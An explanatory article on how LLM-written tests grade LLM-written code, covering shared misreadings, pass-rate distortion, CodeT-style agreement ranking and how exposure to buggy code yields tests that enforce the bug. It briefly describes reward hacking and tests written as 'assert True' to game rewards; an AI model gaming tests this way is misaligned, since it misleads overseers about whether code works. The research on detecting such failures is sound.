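# Independence between test writers and solution writers in LLM code evaluation

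## How generated tests are used to grade generated code

Large language models (LLMs) write a growing share of programs and many of the tests used to check whether those programs work. The *solver* is the model or agent that writes the program, and the *test writer* is the model or agent that writes the tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test writer expected. Both the solver and the test writer should work from the *specification*, the description of the task. They are independent to the extent that a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to make the same mistake. If both misread the specification in the same way, a wrong program passes a wrong test, which raises the score without any improvement in the code.

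### From specification to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. In one problem, the solver must write a function, `circular_shift(x, shift)`, that moves the digits of a number to the right and brings those that fall off the end back to the front. Shifting 123 by 1 gives "312". But if the shift is larger than the number of digits, the function must return the digits reversed, so shifting 123 by 6 should give "321".

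Most programmers would guess otherwise. In an ordinary rotation, six steps bring three digits back to where they started, and the answer is "123". A solver that overlooks the odd rule might write this:

```python
def circular_shift(x, shift):
    s = str(x)
    k = shift % len(s)
    return s[-k:] + s[:-k]
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, so a shift of 6 on three digits becomes a shift of 0. *Function-constrained Program Synthesis* (2023) lists a similar mistake among the failures of GPT-3.5 when it was limited to a restricted set of functions. Its program did not reverse the digits when the shift was a multiple of the length.

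The test writer picks inputs and writes down the expected outputs. A script called a runner executes the program on each input and reports a pass or a fail. Below are the results of four possible tests on a correct program and on the faulty one above.

| Input | Expected output | Is the expectation right? | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123, shift 1 | "312" | yes | pass | pass |
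| 123, shift 6 | "321" | yes | fails never, returns "321": pass | returns "123": fail |
| 123, shift 6 | "123" | no | returns "321": fail | returns "123": pass |
| 12, shift 3 | "21" | yes | pass | pass |

A test writer that also overlooked the reversal rule would expect "123". That test would produce a *false acceptance*, in which a wrong program passes, and a *false rejection* of any correct program. The test on 12 is a milder problem. Its expected output is right, but the faulty program still passes because reversing two digits gives the same result as rotating them by one place.

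False acceptances of this milder sort also occur when humans write the tests. The *EvalPlus Poster* shows a ChatGPT program that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorts the elements and then passes them through a Python set, which does not keep order, but it happened to pass HumanEval's tests. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, models' measured single-attempt success rates fell by up to 19.3%.

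### Oracles, references and scores

The *oracle* is whatever decides the correct output for a test input. In the table, it is the expected string. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by a coding agent, describes two other kinds. A differential oracle runs the same input through a second implementation and compares the outputs. A fixed-point oracle applies a system to itself. For example, the agent's compiler had to compile its own source code into a byte-identical copy of itself.

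A *reference solution* is a program that the evaluators take to be correct. In the HumanEval data that OpenAI published, each specification comes with a reference solution and a list of assertions. A few of those assertions are `assert True`, which no program can fail. Evaluators can also use the reference solution to grade generated tests, by checking whether it passes them. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy as the share of a model's tests that the correct program passes, so if it passes seven out of ten, accuracy is 70%. A stricter measure in the paper counts the suite as correct only if the program passes every test. With either measure, errors in the reference solution lead to errors in the grade.

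Accuracy alone doesn't make a test useful, since even `assert True` is accurate. A useful test must also achieve *fault detection*, which means that it fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference solution. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) applied this standard to tests that models wrote to expose known bugs, with the developers' repaired program as the reference. Only 48.4% of GPT-5's tests, 34.6% of DeepSeek's and 30.5% of Claude's met it.

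When real faulty programs are scarce, testers make *mutants*, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate defect. For example, a correct `circular_shift` reverses a number's digits if the shift is larger than the number of digits. A mutant that reverses them if the shift is at least as large would turn 12 into 21 when the shift is 2, and a test that expects "12" would catch it. The share of mutants that a test suite catches is its mutation score. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, cites a system called MuTAP that reached a score of 93.57% on HumanEval by showing the model the mutants it had missed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues preferred a collection of wrong programs written by models to mutants, because small artificial edits can look quite unlike real bugs.

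The usual score for the solver is *pass@1*, the expected share of problems that it solves with a single attempt. It belongs to a family, pass@k, in which a problem counts as solved if any of k programs passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues sample n programs per problem, count the c that pass, and average the following quantity over all problems:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

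The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n all fail. For k = 1, the expression reduces to c/n. The variable c is the number of programs that pass, which equals the number of correct programs only if the tests classify every program correctly.

### Why the expected output is the weak point

A test input only has to be valid, so anyone who knows that `circular_shift` takes two whole numbers can propose 123 and 6. But to write the expected output, the test writer has to solve the task for that one input, including applying the odd rule about reversal, and can make the same mistakes as the solution writer.

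Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, checked this by hand. They had GPT-4.1-nano write complete tests for seven benchmarks and traced each incorrect test to its cause. On six of the benchmarks, the error was in the expected output in 80% to 91% of cases, and on the seventh they found no bad inputs. GPT-4.1-nano is a small, older model, so the exact split may not hold for current ones, but the reason for it still applies. Some systems handle inputs and outputs separately. For example, TestChain, which *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) introduced, gives the inputs to a "Designer" agent and the outputs to a "Calculator" agent that can run Python.

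How often the expected output is wrong depends heavily on the model and the task. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, report that only 35–51% of the tests that a Gemma model wrote for BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks, were valid. By contrast, *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports that only 623 of 14,320 generated tests (about 4%) contained an expectation that contradicted the reference implementation, while far more failed because they did not compile or run.

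Compilation errors are visible, but a wrong expected output in a test may not be, because coverage, the most common automatic measure of test quality, records only which lines of a program the tests execute. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with incorrect expectations can pass on faulty code and also cover it, so an evaluation based on passing and coverage rewards the bad test. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining the right output the *oracle problem*. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) argues that this problem matters more now that non-experts rely on AI-generated code they cannot check.

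### Four uses of generated tests

**Benchmarks.** Benchmark makers need many tests per problem, and models supply them cheaply. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods. In direct generation, a model writes both the inputs and the outputs. In the other method, a generator supplies only the inputs and a reference solution computes the outputs, so the oracle doesn't depend on the model. On problems from the AtCoder programming contests, a suite of 50 tests rejected every known wrong submission for 11.3% of problems with direct generation and 23.4% with the reference-based method. A good oracle therefore helps a lot, but most suites still accepted at least one wrong submission because their inputs missed the relevant cases. The same weakness showed up in LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark that uses the reference-based method. The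 LeetCode website's judging system found errors in 20% of the model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests for medium problems, and in 40% of those that had passed for hard ones.

**Choosing among candidates.** A model can write a hundred programs for one task, and someone then has to pick one. Good tests are very valuable here. With 100 samples per problem from an early OpenAI model, Chen and colleagues solved 44.5% of HumanEval by picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, and 77.5% by picking one that passed the benchmark's own tests. In ordinary use no such tests exist, so developers generate them. Taherkhani and colleagues run every candidate on every generated test, group the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and score each group:

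$$\text{score} = (\text{tests passed}) \times \sqrt{\text{programs in the group}}$$

Suppose there are ten tests for `circular_shift`, two of which wrongly expect plain rotation for large shifts. Nine candidates contain the same mistake and pass all ten tests, for a score of 30. Four correct candidates pass eight, for a score of 16. The faulty group scores higher, and because the method then uses the top group to judge the tests, the two bad tests are accepted as valid. This example is constructed, and on real benchmarks the method considerably raised the share of valid tests. But it treats programs and tests as independent evidence even when they share a mistake, as they do here.

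**Training rewards.** In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes programs, a runner tests them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make passing programs more likely. If the tests accept an incorrect program, training reinforces the mistake. Ma and colleagues warn of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit weaknesses in the tests instead of writing correct code.

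**Accepting an agent's work.** Coding agents often write a program, write tests for it, and keep editing until the tests pass. The agent that Monperrus studied, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, worked this way and ran its main test scripts 125 times. At one point its toolchain dropped a constant from a multiplication instruction, so compiled programs computed the wrong addresses for array elements. The test for this feature wrote values into an array and read them back using the same wrong formula, so the errors cancelled and the test passed. The fault appeared only when a program tried to read its command-line arguments, an array that the Linux kernel had filled in. This is the `circular_shift` problem in a real system, though a single session with a single model is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

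### Three kinds of independence

**Independence of information** means that neither writer sees the other's output, reasoning or working files. *Hidden tests*, which the solver cannot see while it writes, meet half of this condition. The other half, keeping the program hidden from the test writer, is far from standard practice. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) looked at 20 LLM-based methods for writing oracles and found that 75% put the program under test into the prompt. This is often reasonable, because the code helps the model write tests that run. Recording what the program does today is harmless when the tests are meant to catch changes in behaviour after later edits, but it is a serious problem when they are meant to check whether the program was right in the first place.

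**Independence of model** means that the two writers have different weights and different training data. Two separate sessions of one model can have full independence of information and still both expect "123", because the same training led both to assume an ordinary rotation. Huang, Du and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier system in which several agents discuss the right oracle. They argue that the agents share one interpretation of the description because they all work from it with near-identical instructions. Different models may also share much of their training data, so this kind of independence is a matter of degree.

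**Independence of incentive** means that neither writer gains from the other's success. If training rewards the test writer whenever the solver's program passes, the test writer can maximize its reward with `assert True`, which checks nothing. If training instead rewards it whenever the program fails, it can maximize its reward by writing tests with impossible expectations. An agent that may stop work as soon as its own tests pass has a similar conflict of interest, even if nobody intended it. Using two different models does not remove the conflict, and neither does preventing them from seeing each other's work.

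### Independent verification in avionics

The idea that someone other than the author should check a program is much older than language models, and aviation standards require it. In 1992, the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued DO-178B, a guideline for aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration used it to decide whether such software was reliable enough to certify. DO-178C replaced it in 2012 and kept the independence requirement.

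DO-178B sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do and sets objectives for each level. A project must meet some of these "with independence", which means that someone other than the author must verify the item and the project must document the separation. Independence costs money, and the standard requires the most of it where failures would do the most harm. It applies to 25 of 66 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 14 of 65 at Level B, and 2 of 57 at Level C, where a failure is major but less dangerous. An automated tool can sometimes take the place of the second person, but if it replaces human review, the project must first qualify the tool.

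The avionics rule relies on the verifier being a different person from the author, with a different education and different habits. The verifier can know the author's work, since reviewing the source code is part of the job. The analogy with LLMs is imperfect because a second session of the same model lacks these differences. Even separate people may be less independent than they seem. Researchers have studied this through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification.

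## How shared errors distort scores

Whether the two writers are people or models, a shared mistake distorts a score by letting wrong programs pass. Three quantities determine how large the distortion is. Let *a* be the share of a solver's programs that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct program passes the tests, and *m* the chance that a wrong program passes. Adding the correct programs that pass to the wrong ones that pass gives

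$$\text{observed pass rate} = a \cdot s + (1-a) \cdot m$$

If a solver writes correct programs 60% of the time and the tests pass 95% of correct programs, the observed pass rate depends on m, the share of incorrect programs that also pass. The observed rate is 0.57 + 0.08 = 65% when m = 0.2 and 0.57 + 0.20 = 77% when m = 0.5, even though the code is equally good in both cases.

A higher m also makes a pass weaker evidence that a program is correct. The share of passing programs that are correct is about 88% (0.57/0.65) in the first case and about 74% (0.57/0.77) in the second. If a developer accepts every program that passes, about one in eight accepted programs will be faulty in the first case and about one in four in the second.

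### How a shared misreading raises the score

As in the `circular_shift` example, a wrong program can pass because no test triggers its fault, or because the expected output contains the same mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that the second kind of failure can happen without any cheating or pressure to score well.

A small hypothetical model isolates this second route. Suppose each task has one tempting misreading, and the solver and the test writer each make it on 20% of tasks. A program passes if and only if both writers read the task the same way. If they both misread a share *j* of the tasks, they both read a share 0.6 + *j* correctly, so the pass rate is 0.6 + 2*j*.

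If the two writers err independently, j is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the pass rate is 68%, below the true accuracy of 80%, because bad tests mostly reject correct programs. If the writers always misread the same tasks, j is 0.2 and every program passes. Each extra percentage point of shared misreading adds two points to the score, one from wrong programs that now pass and one from correct programs that bad tests no longer reject. Linked errors therefore raise both s and m, and they make bad tests harder to notice because fewer programs fail them.

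*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models' pass rates on their own tests exceeded their pass rates on ground-truth tests by up to 40% when the model also supplied the expected outputs, and by up to 5% when a correct solution computed them. Missing edge cases explain some of the gap, so it does not measure shared misreadings alone.

### Why rankings can reverse

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, which are models that grade answers directly. In the notation used here, it becomes

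$$\text{observed pass rate} = m + (s-m) \cdot a$$

If s and m are the same for every solver, the errors shift the scores and narrow the gaps between them. A solver that never writes a correct program still scores m, and each point of true accuracy adds s − m points to the score. With s = 0.95, a true gap of ten points between two solvers becomes 7.5 points when m is 0.2 and 4.5 points when m is 0.5. The order stays the same as long as s exceeds m, but a small gap becomes harder to tell from noise.

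The shift can also be downward. Lee and colleagues show that the observed score is too high when true accuracy is below m/(m + 1 − s) and too low when it is above. For s = 0.95, that threshold is 80% when m is 0.2 and about 91% when m is 0.5. A very strong solver writes so few wrong programs that false rejections lower its score more than false acceptances raise it.

Comparisons between solvers become unreliable when m differs between them. Suppose a stronger solver, with a = 0.7, is scored on tests from an isolated writer, with m = 0.2. Its score is 0.665 + 0.06 = 0.725, or 72.5%. A weaker solver, with a = 0.6, is scored on tests that share its mistakes, with m = 0.5, and gets 77%. The weaker solver scores 4.5 points higher although it is ten points worse. In this example, the order reverses once the weaker solver's m exceeds about 0.39. This can happen if each solver writes its own tests,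 or if one model writes the tests for a whole benchmark and is then scored on it alongside other models.

Evaluators who know s and m can work backwards to the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - m}{s - m}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the two error rates from a human-labelled sample. For the weaker solver above, the correction gives (0.77 − 0.5)/0.45 = 60%, which is its true score. But if the evaluators measured m on the stronger solver and reused it, they would get (0.77 − 0.2)/0.75 = 76%, and the weaker solver would still score above the stronger one's 70%.

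*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure with real judges. The error from a borrowed m grows as s − m shrinks, because the correction divides by that difference. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, s − m for one judge was 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with high apparent confidence.

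Even when all solvers face the same human-written tests, m differs between them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval's original tests and used the much larger HumanEval+ suite to decide which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its m was 0.97, plausibly because strong models make subtler mistakes, which simple tests miss. An estimate of m therefore goes out of date whenever the solver changes, even if the tests stay the same.

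*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the opposite, that weaker models are worse, because its main comparison uses the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes, and weak models write many more. For example, if the weak model were 10% accurate, the strong model were 90% accurate, and all correct programs passed, Iyengar's two values of m would imply that about 12% of the weak model's passing programs were wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

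Model rankings can change when the tests change. Ma and colleagues regraded models on 101 LiveCodeBench problems with a stronger set of tests. Average pass@1 fell by 9.56% in relative terms, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B swapped ranks. The experiment varied the strength of the tests, not their independence, but both affect the score through m.

### Why more samples and more tests do not cure it

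One tempting remedy is to keep sampling programs until one passes. Iyengar gives a formula for how well this works. Let P be the observed pass rate on a task. If the solver writes N programs for the task, and someone picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

$$\frac{a \cdot s}{P}\left(1-(1-P)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one program passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front is the share of passing programs that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. In the example with a = 0.6, success can't exceed 88% with m = 0.2, or 74% with m = 0.5. With m = 0.5, three samples give 73%, so more samples add very little.

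Variation in the difficulty of real tasks makes the problem worse, because a pass is least trustworthy on the tasks that need many attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. It was zero for some weak models when the penalty was high.

Another remedy is to write more tests. If each test has a chance *p* of detecting the error in a wrong program, and the tests succeed or fail independently of one another, then *n* tests detect it with probability

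$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each test independently had a probability p = 0.1 of detecting an error, fifty tests would detect more than 99% of errors. But tests from one writer tend to resemble each other. If all fifty tests of `circular_shift` use shifts smaller than the length of the number, they will all miss a fault that appears only for larger shifts.

Ma and colleagues account for this with a correlation, ρ, between one test detecting an error and another test detecting it. They borrow a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one household tells a pollster less than interviewing ten strangers. It replaces the n real tests with a smaller number of effective ones:

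$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and stops there. The chance of detection then has an approximate ceiling:

$$1-(1-p)^{1/\rho}$$

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, even an unlimited suite is equivalent to only 20 independent tests, so the chance of detection is at most 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With ρ = 0.2, it is equivalent to five tests, and the chance is at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The table shows how the chance of detection grows with the number of tests when p = 0.1.

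| Number of tests | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 31% |
| 50 | over 99% | 78% | 39% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 87% | 41% |
| No limit | 100% | 88% | 41% |

The formula is a heuristic, which Ma and colleagues describe as an approximating model. The average correlation determines how much the number of detections varies, but not the chance that every test misses. Two cases with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2 illustrate this. In the first, there is a 36% chance that the test writer thinks of the relevant kind of input. If so, each test has a 28% chance of detecting the error. If not, no test can detect it, so the overall chance of detection can't exceed 36%, however many tests are written. In the second, the detection rate varies from suite to suite and may be tiny but is never zero, so the chance of detection approaches 100% as tests are added.

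Still, measured results do level off. On TCGBench, Ma and colleagues' collection of contest problems, the detection rate flattened out well below 100% as they added random inputs. On its AtCoder problems, 100 random tests detected about 83% of wrong submissions, while 50 tests designed around known human solutions and mistakes detected about 94%. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when generated tests were used to find the best of several programs of graded quality. Ten tests from DeepSeek-R1 identified the best program for 83.8% of HumanEval problems, and adding more raised that to 91.6%. With two smaller models, results stopped improving at about 20 tests.

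The correlation ρ describes how the tests relate to each other, while any link between the tests and the solver enters the formula through p. If the test writer and the solver both treat `circular_shift` as an ordinary rotation, no test can detect the fault, so p and the ceiling are both zero, however varied the inputs are. A test writer with no connection to the solver can still produce a repetitive suite with a high ρ. Variety among the tests and independence from the solver are therefore separate problems.

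Adding more graders has a similar limit, because a majority vote cancels mistakes that graders make separately but strengthens those that most of them share. Iyengar tested eight LLM judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Using a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less and the majority vote helped.

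### CodeT and ranking by agreement

If neither the programs nor the tests are reliable, their agreement might still be informative. CodeT, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *CODET*, was an influential early attempt to use it, and the scoring rule of Taherkhani and colleagues descends from it. CodeT samples 100 programs for a task from a language model. It then samples tests from the same model with a separate prompt, which contains the task description but none of the programs. It groups the programs by the tests they pass, as the later method does, and scores each group:

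$$\text{score} = (\text{programs in the group}) \times (\text{tests they pass})$$

CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, this raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, without any human-written tests.

The method assumes that programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs are so diverse that two of them are very unlikely to behave identically by chance. If both assumptions hold, a large group of programs that passes many tests is probably correct, because wrong programs would fall into many small groups.

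The HumanEval task `sort_array` shows how the second assumption can fail. The function must sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if that sum is even. The description writes this sum as "sum( first index value, last index value)", which a reader could take to mean the sum of everything from the first value to the last. For the list `[1, 3, 4]`, the correct sum is 5, so the function should return `[1, 3, 4]`. A function based on the misreading would get 8 and return `[4, 3, 1]`.

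Suppose there are ten programs and twenty tests for this task, and every test uses a list on which the two readings disagree. Six programs and twelve tests share the misreading, while the other four programs and eight tests are correct. The wrong group scores 6 × 12 = 72 and the correct group 4 × 8 = 32, so CodeT returns a wrong program. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs to give the tests more weight. That changes the scores to about 29 and 16, so the wrong group still scores higher.

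A similar case occurred with code-cushman-001, an older OpenAI model. For `sort_array`, the top group had four programs that misread the task and summed the whole list, and it passed 138 tests. The correct group had three programs and passed 158 tests. Multiplying programs by tests gives 552 for the incorrect group and 474 for the correct one. Using the square root of the number of programs instead gives 276 and about 274, so the incorrect group still scored slightly higher, even though more tests supported the correct programs.

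Sampling programs and tests separately doesn't prevent this. The outcome in the constructed example is what one would expect from a model that misreads the task 60% of the time, whether it is writing a program or a test. Larger samples don't help either, because they make the misreading more likely to be the majority among both programs and tests.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) proved in *B4* that, as the number of programs grows and the tests stay fixed, CodeT's chance of preferring a given wrong group falls towards zero if correct programs are common enough, and rises towards one if they are too rare. They also measured how often wrong programs pass wrong tests on HumanEval. Across five models, the rate was close to zero for most problems, which helps to explain why CodeT works well on average. But an average can hide the problems that matter here, which are the ones that are easy to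 misread.

The same paper proposes a better scoring rule, which assumes that many wrong programs are unlikely to pass many wrong tests. In the constructed `sort_array` example, this rule would still select the larger group's misreading, because it favors the explanation in which wrong programs pass wrong tests fewer times. That happened 72 times if the smaller group is correct, but only 32 times if the larger group is correct.

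Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the CodeT paper that their second assumption "does not always hold". On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked another group first. They attributed about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. Current models misread such simple tasks less often, but the assumption remains in use. *UCoder* (2025) trains a model without human-written solutions by treating the largest cluster of agreeing programs as correct, on the grounds that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

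More recent evidence counts against that as a general rule. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a manual analysis of about 650 partly correct programs, which found that on some problems many solutions failed in the same way on the same inputs. On one problem, many programs used a loop where a direct formula would have worked, and they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. On other problems, programs failed different tests, but often because of the same underlying mistake. Counting distinct patterns of failure can therefore make wrong programs look more diverse than they are.

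*ExeCRE* (2026) includes a case in which wrong programs agree with one another and mislead a majority vote. Its alternative estimates an error rate for each program from the whole pattern of agreement, and gives less weight to programs that often disagree with the rest. If the estimate seems too unreliable, the method falls back on the tests published with the problem. This approach identified correct programs better than simple voting did. But it still estimates error rates by comparing programs with one another, and a mistake that nearly all of them share produces the same pattern of agreement as a correct answer.

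## When the test writer sees the solution

CodeT generates its tests without showing the model any of the programs, so a program and a test share a mistake only if the model makes it twice. Many other test generators put the program in the prompt, so a test writer that would have read the specification correctly can copy a mistake from the code.

### How code becomes evidence of intent

Suppose a test writer receives the specification of `circular_shift` and the faulty program that ignores the reversal rule. For the input 123 with a shift of 6, it can work out the expected output by applying the rule, which gives "321", or by tracing the program, which gives "123". Tracing a few lines of code is often easier than interpreting a sentence of English, and it usually gives the right answer because most published code does roughly what its author wanted. But when the program is wrong, the test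 records the program's output instead of the output the specification requires, and the faulty program passes.

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, describe a small function, `find_sum(a, b)`, that returns a + b + 1. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote five tests for it, and all five expected the extra 1. One of them expected 1 and 2 to sum to 4. Copilot had no written specification, but the function's name should have been a strong hint that the extra 1 was a bug.

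The same thing happens with real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, describe a Java method that should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents match, even if their object types differ. The faulty version returned false when it compared the string "abc" with a `StringBuilder` (another text type) containing "abc". A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that the two were not equal.

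To recognize such tests, evaluators run each one on both the faulty program and the reference solution. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* names the four possible outcomes:

| | Passes on the reference | Fails on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the faulty program** | fault-revealing | invalid |
| **Passes on the faulty program** | weak | fault-enforcing |

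Zhao and colleagues call fault-enforcing tests "misguided". They had 11 models write tests for 318 methods with known bugs from open-source Java projects, once from the buggy version and once from the fixed one. The buggy versions led to significantly more misguided tests and fewer tests that exposed the bug. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to different tests, and buggy code in the prompt raised the relative probability of tests that asserted the buggy behaviour.

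A developer or tool can give the test writer the program explicitly by pasting it into the prompt. The test writer can also receive it implicitly, when someone asks a model for a program and then asks for tests in the same conversation. A language model generates each piece of text from everything that came before it, so the earlier program influences the tests.

### How much detection falls

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured both routes using five models (listed in the table below) and three benchmarks: HumanEval+, BigCodeBench, and MBPP, a set of 974 introductory Python problems.

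To collect faulty programs, the researchers first had each model write ten solutions per task and ran these on the benchmark's own tests. They kept programs that gave at least one wrong output and dropped those that crashed. They also removed programs that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any test suite would catch those. If several programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults in the final collection were fairly subtle.

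The models then wrote tests in a fresh session from one of three inputs: the task description alone, the description and the faulty program, or the faulty program alone. A model could revise tests that did not compile, but it could not change an expected output after the program produced a different one.

Tests written from the task alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Adding the program to the task description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points. The paper gives this figure as 13.2%, but it must mean percentage points, because a relative fall of 13.2% would only lower 25% to about 22%.

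Detection was 15.1 points lower with the program alone than with the task description alone. Adding the description to the program raised detection by only 1.9 points, even though the description is the only input that contains the right answer. This gain was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

For the implicit route, Konstantinou and colleagues built a conversation in which the model appeared to have just answered the task with the faulty program, then asked it for tests. The last column of the table below shows how many percentage points lower detection was than when the same model worked from the task description alone.

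| Model | Program pasted in | With summary | With chain-of-thought | With verification | Program earlier in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
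| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

The bottom row averages the figures above it. The paper's text gives 11.7 for the conversation and 13.4 for chain-of-thought, which do not match its results for the individual models.

Scores fell about as much when the program appeared earlier in the conversation as when it was pasted into the prompt. Reasoning before answering did not prevent the drop. In the conversation condition, GPT-5-mini lost 13.6 points with reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 13.8 without it.

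The researchers discarded every correct program, so the experiment measures the effect of exposure only when the code is wrong, not the average effect. In the pass-rate formula, it bears on m, the chance that a wrong program passes, but not on s, the chance that a correct one does. The researchers also deliberately chose subtle faults, so 25% is not an estimate of how many ordinary bugs a tester would find. Still, working from the specification does not guarantee good tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that expected outputs written from the specification improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable without a human check.

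Konstantinou and colleagues also tested whether seeing the program helps more when the task description is poor. They repeated the MBPP experiment with three weakened versions of each description: one left out information, one used vaguer words, and one changed the syntax and formatting. Tests written from these descriptions alone still beat tests written from the original description plus the program, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points. They conclude that the description alone is better whatever its quality, but this is too broad, because MBPP's tasks are simple and familiar enough that a model can often guess what a vague description means. If the specification of `circular_shift` left out the reversal rule, no test writer could work out that 123 shifted by 6 should give "321".

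### Prompts that leave the code in place

The middle columns of the table cover three attempts to improve the tests without hiding the program. In the summary condition, the model described the program in words before writing tests. With chain-of-thought prompting, it first reasoned about the expected behaviour. With chain-of-verification, it wrote tests and then answered questions meant to uncover mistakes in them. None of these closed the gap, and chain-of-thought made it considerably wider for GPT-4.1-mini. A model that takes the program as evidence of the intended behaviour can reason carefully and still predict the wrong output.

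Warning the model that the solution may be wrong doesn't seem to be enough either. Ficek and colleagues had models write tests to rank programs, with and without a candidate solution in the prompt. Every model's tests ranked programs noticeably worse when the prompt included the solution, even with a warning that the solution "may or may not be correct".

Removing the code from the test writer's prompt did help. Zhao and colleagues asked a model to describe what a method was supposed to do, without quoting its code, and gave the test writer this description in place of the method. Misguided tests became less common, and tests that exposed bugs became more common. For buggy methods, adding the description while leaving the code in the prompt did not meaningfully help. This may explain why summaries failed in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, whose test writers could still see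 the program.

A description derived from buggy code can still expose the bug, because a method's name and the surrounding code often reveal its purpose, and a good description leaves out the faulty details. In the Java example, a model given only the description correctly expected the two copies of "abc" to be equal. The approach still depends on how well the model can guess what the code was meant to do. `circular_shift` would again be a hard case, since neither its name nor the faulty program indicates the reversal rule.

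### Good inputs with wrong expected outputs

Test counts don't support one of the simpler explanations of the gap that Konstantinou and colleagues also considered, that a model writes fewer tests when it sees the program. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,521 tests from the task alone and 1,951 when it also had the code, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the task alone and 7,789 with chain-of-verification, and again the smaller set did better.

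Coverage doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-5-mini's tests executed 96.6% of the lines when it had the task alone and 96.7% when it had the task and the solution. For the other four models, the two figures were also within half a percentage point of each other.

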